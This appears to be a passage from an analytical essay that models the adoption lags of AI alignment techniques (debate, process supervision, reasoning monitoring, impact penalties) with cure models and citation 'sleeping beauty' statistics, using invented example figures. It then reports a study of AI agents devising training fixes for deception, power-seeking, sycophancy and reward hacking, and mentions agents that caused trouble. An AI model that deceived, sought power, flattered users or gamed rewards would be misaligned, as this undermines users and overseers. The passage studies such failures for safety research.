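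*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives two cautions that apply here. First, a cure model describes proportions in a population and is not a tool for classifying individuals. With the original inputs, debate's eight years and seven months would give a 74% chance of no adoption, but that is only a starting point, to be adjusted for what people know about debate itself. Second, "cured" can mean that the hazard has become negligible rather than that the subject is immune. This meaning suits techniques better, since someone might always find a use for an old idea.

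### Why a short record cannot settle it

A large "never" group and very long lags can produce almost the same data for years. The middle column of the table below uses the same invented inputs as before. In the right-hand column, developers eventually adopt every technique, after an average lag of 12 years.

| Years from proposal | Not yet adopted: 40% never, others average 6 years | Not yet adopted: none never, all average 12 years |
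|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 92% |
| 3 | 76% | 78% |
| 5 | 66% | 66% |
| 10 | 51% | 43% |
| 20 | 42% | 19% |

For the first five years, the two columns stay within two percentage points of each other. With 50 techniques, the standard error at year five would be about seven points, too large to tell which column was right. Yet for a technique that has gone ten years without adoption, the chance that it will never be adopted is 78% under one column's assumptions and zero under the other's.

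Estimating the "never" group reliably requires sufficient follow-up, the statistical term for watching long enough to see every event that is going to happen. Otherwise, as Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain, there is no way to tell from the data which group a late censored case belongs to.

Real studies can seldom meet that standard exactly. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, propose a looser one, under which follow-up is long enough if no more than, say, 1% of the uncured cases would have their event after the study ends. With exponential lags averaging six years, that takes

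$$6 \times \ln 100 \approx 28 \text{ years}$$

An observer who started when debate was proposed in 2018 would have to keep watching until about 2046. If the average lag were 12 years, they would have to watch for 55 years.

The RECeUS method is slightly less demanding. It divides the share of uncured cases that are still waiting at the end of the study by the share of all cases that are still waiting, and accepts a cure model only if this ratio is below 0.05 and the estimated cured share is above 2.5%. In the example with a 40% "never" group, the ratio is 0.37 after ten years and doesn't fall below 0.05 until year 23.

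People are most likely to misread an adoption curve when it flattens out. The Kaplan-Meier curve for the ten invented techniques ended at 37%, which does not show that developers will never adopt 37% of techniques. Yuen and Musta warn that people who judge by eye whether follow-up was long enough can overestimate the cured group (here, techniques that will never be adopted), because the level of the curve also includes cases that are still waiting.

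A leukaemia trial shows how much the length of follow-up matters. With more than seven years of data, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found that the survival curve ended in a long flat stretch, with no events for over a year. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling. They also describe a study that fitted cure models to six cancer trials, each at two dates. The early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable.

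### What preceded the returns

Since the dates can't separate the groups, the circumstances of past returns may be more useful. "Return" is a loose term here, because only the impact penalties were ever dormant under the 24-month rule.

| Technique | Models able to run it | New practical need | Cheaper experiments | People who carried the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Language models that could argue and judge | None obvious | Models replaced hired debaters and judges | Irving co-wrote the 2018 proposal and later theory |
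| Process supervision | Agents that take many steps | Working out which steps helped in a long task | Sampled continuations replaced human labels | None obvious |
| Reasoning monitoring | Models that write long reasoning | Agents that could do real damage | A weaker model could do the reading | Lanham continued the work at Anthropic |
| AUP | Agents that operate software | Unwanted actions by such agents | Reviewers' scores replaced learned values | None, since newcomers adapted it |

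Capable models came before every return, but they became available to the whole field at once, so they can't explain why some techniques returned and others didn't. AUP and relative reachability are roughly comparable because the same new agents and the same new need existed for both, yet nobody appears to have brought relative reachability back. One difference is that Overman and Bayati could replace AUP's learned values with something a language model can supply, while relative reachability still needs a way to compare states. This suggests that a technique also has to be adaptable to the new systems, though a single pair of cases is weak evidence.

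A new need seems to matter more for adoption than for research. Research on debate recovered without an accident to prompt it, but the technique still has no documented adoption. OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after its agents caused trouble.

Cheaper experiments may be the most underrated condition for reviving a stalled technique. New York University's debate study needed people who had read a long story and could argue about it, while Elasky and colleagues could test eight combinations of models and tasks without hiring debaters. A technique that costs less to test gets tested more often, including by people with only a passing interest in it.

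### When conditions change the hazard

The cure model's figures are based on the assumption that an adoptable technique has the same chance of adoption every year. If a technique depends on capable models, its chance may be close to zero for years and then jump, so the years without adoption are very weak evidence about its prospects.

Suppose again that developers will never adopt 40% of techniques. The others have a hazard of 2% a year until models can run them, and 30% a year afterward. After eight years without capable models, and then after three more years with them, the chance that an unadopted technique belongs to the "never" group is

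$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6\,e^{-0.02 \times 8}} \approx 44\%, \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6\,e^{-(0.02 \times 8\, +\, 0.3 \times 3)}} \approx 66\%$$

The first eight years of waiting raise the chance that the technique is finished by only four percentage points, and the next three raise it by 22. With a constant hazard and a six-year average lag, the first eight years would have raised it to 72%.

An observer should therefore mainly count the years since the conditions a technique needs were met. Language-model agents were operating test phones by 2024, so impact penalties for such agents have had about two years of real opportunity, not eight. Debate has had perhaps three years, counting from the first strong results with language models.

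This reasoning can also excuse any failure, because a technique's supporters can always say that the right conditions haven't arrived. They can guard against this by naming the conditions in advance. Ought came close in 2022 when it predicted that trouble with early advanced systems would push people toward supervising process, if the method was ready. OpenAI's agents caused trouble in 2026. The remedies the company described for its long-running model included monitoring and new tests, but not process supervision. That counts somewhat against Ought's prediction, though it is one company's response to a few incidents.

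Hazards can also jump downward. If models stop writing readable reasoning, developers that haven't yet adopted reasoning monitoring may never have the chance.

### Papers that sleep

Alignment has too few revivals to show how often neglected ideas return. Researchers have used the dated citations of millions of papers across science to look for "sleeping beauties", papers that go unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention. The term comes from *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004), which searched about 20 million articles for them. Of roughly a million articles from 1988, 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four. The longer a paper had averaged at most one citation a year, the less likely it was to attract attention later.

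The most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that tries to combine gravity with quantum physics. Nobody but Romans cited it for ten years. Joseph Polchinski then rediscovered the phenomenon it described, a colleague of his remembered the paper, and it received 64 citations in four years. The field had become ready for the idea, which would have returned even without that colleague, but the old paper might have stayed forgotten.

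*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) counts "sleeping beauties", papers that are rarely cited for years and then cited often. Its closest comparison to AI is engineering and computer science, where 1,155,532 papers averaged at most one citation a year for ten years. Of these, 367 (about one in 3,150) averaged at least five a year for the next ten. As with dormancy, the count depends on the threshold. In physics, shortening the required sleep from ten years to five raised the number of sleeping beauties from 389 to 1,801.

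Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided fixed thresholds by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient:

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{p} \frac{L_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}, \qquad L_t = c_0 + \frac{t}{p}\,(c_p - c_0)$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations a paper receives in year $t$ after publication, and $p$ is the year with the most. $L_t$ is the height in year $t$ of a straight line from the paper's first year to its peak, so the numerator is how far the paper's citations fall below that line. The denominator gives less weight to years when the paper was already getting several citations.

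Suppose a paper has no citations until year 10, when it receives ten. The line rises by one citation a year, so the shortfalls are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 in year 9, and

$$B = 0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + 9 = 45$$

A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line scores zero.

Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for more than 22 million papers from over a century. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. They found no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional, whereas Van Raan had found it rare. Both can be right, because a continuous range can have very few papers at its high end. A score of about 33 was enough to put a paper in the top 1%, so the invented paper above would easily qualify with just ten citations after its long dormancy. As *Delayed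 Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out, anyone who wants a list of sleeping beauties still has to choose a cut-off.

Some awakenings might be luck. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, pointed out that if citation is a random process, a quiet paper can become popular by chance, without anyone having overlooked its importance. Ke and colleagues tested two simple versions of this idea on physics papers. When they shuffled citations at random, without letting any paper cite a later one, no paper scored above 30, whereas at least one real physics paper scored 1,722. A simulation in which already popular papers attract more citations also produced no scores that extreme. Chance may explain many mild cases, but neither model explains the papers that stayed dormant for a long time.

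Researchers in other fields often revived the dormant papers. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Step rewards had a similar history on a smaller scale, since people building agents adopted them for reasons unrelated to the original safety argument. A search for signs of revival should therefore extend beyond the community that first proposed a technique.

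None of this identifies a sleeper before it is rediscovered. Until then, a paper has no late peak, so its score is low whether it will become a classic or deserves to be forgotten. The rate of one in 3,150 also can't be applied directly to alignment techniques, because most of the papers it is based on were never leading proposals in their fields. It is mainly a warning against judging the prospects of neglected ideas by the famous ones that returned.

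### Citations and use

Citations record attention from researchers, but adoption lag depends on use. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, compared the two using patents, which cite papers relevant to an invention. US patents cited about 4% of biomedical papers. Papers with more citations from other papers tended to have more from patents, but the correlation was weak (0.23). The papers that researchers recognised late overlapped little with those that patents cited late. Patents also cited more than 6,000 papers that had no citations from other papers.

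Sleeping beauties nonetheless seem to have more practical use than most papers. Van Raan (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, found that patents cited 16% of sleeping beauties in physics, 23% in chemistry and 29% in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of papers in general. This comparison favors sleeping beauties because, by definition, they received at least 50 citations after waking. A fairer comparison would be with other well-cited papers.

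A dormant paper's first patent citation could come before or after researchers began citing it heavily. Likewise, a company could be using an alignment technique that researchers ignore, and a technique that is popular with researchers could fail to reach any product. Patent citations are an imperfect measure of adoption, since patent examiners can add them and many inventions have no patent. For frontier models, a system card that describes the technique's use is much better evidence than a citation in either a paper or a patent.

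The patent data also seem to show lags getting shorter. The average time from a sleeping physics paper's publication to its first patent citation fell from 17.2 years for papers from 1980–1982 to 11.9 years for those from 1992–1994. Van Raan is cautious about the trend because the lags vary so much. The patent records also stop around 2013, so the longest lag they could capture is more than 30 years for a paper from 1980 but only about 19 for one from 1994. Missing the longest lags among the newer papers could explain part of the decline, and possibly all of it.

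### Old lags when AI does the research

The lags measured so far come from a period when people did most alignment research. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported how well AI agents could do part of that work at Anthropic. They chose ten problems that existing benchmarks could measure, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

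For each problem, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared their results. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

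The agents were judged on the geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods achieved from 26% of the possible improvement for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. These methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on larger models.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The conditions favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts.

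Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas make better starting points. In 30 runs, the agents had to begin by faithfully implementing a person's idea, which they could then improve or abandon. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current automated researchers may not need guidance from experienced people, but they caution that the comparison doesn't show whether human ideas help, because both groups had read the same literature, most of it written by people. In a single run on sycophancy without the literature survey, the improvement fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

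An agent that reads old papers could connect a forgotten idea to a current problem, as Polchinski's colleague did. But the agents in the study mostly followed the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power-seeking 95% did. On their own, they would probably pass over a neglected technique. When the researchers added a judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the winning methods became more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In broader safety tests, the novel method did better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

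The study applies least to techniques such as debate, which is meant for supervising work that people can't reliably judge. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with measurable answers and contrast them with that kind of supervision. rohinmshah, writing about Google DeepMind's plans, compares using AI for alignment research to hiring more staff. More gets done, but a new hire's work may look good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it.

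Faster research also shortens only part of a lag. Suppose a technique would take six years to reach adoption: two years of research and four of waiting for capable models and a company that needs it. Doing the research ten times as fast would reduce the total to 4.2 years. The wait could also shrink if AI speeds up the development of new models, or if a company's own agents test techniques on its next model. In one early trial of such testing, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a set of safety audits, compared with 72% for the released model.

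Automated research could also make the "never" group much larger. The agents in the main study produced 1,601 methods. Even if developers adopted the winning method for each of the ten problems, more than 99% would go unused. The adopted methods might have lags of a few months, while any given method's chance of reaching a frontier model might fall close to zero.
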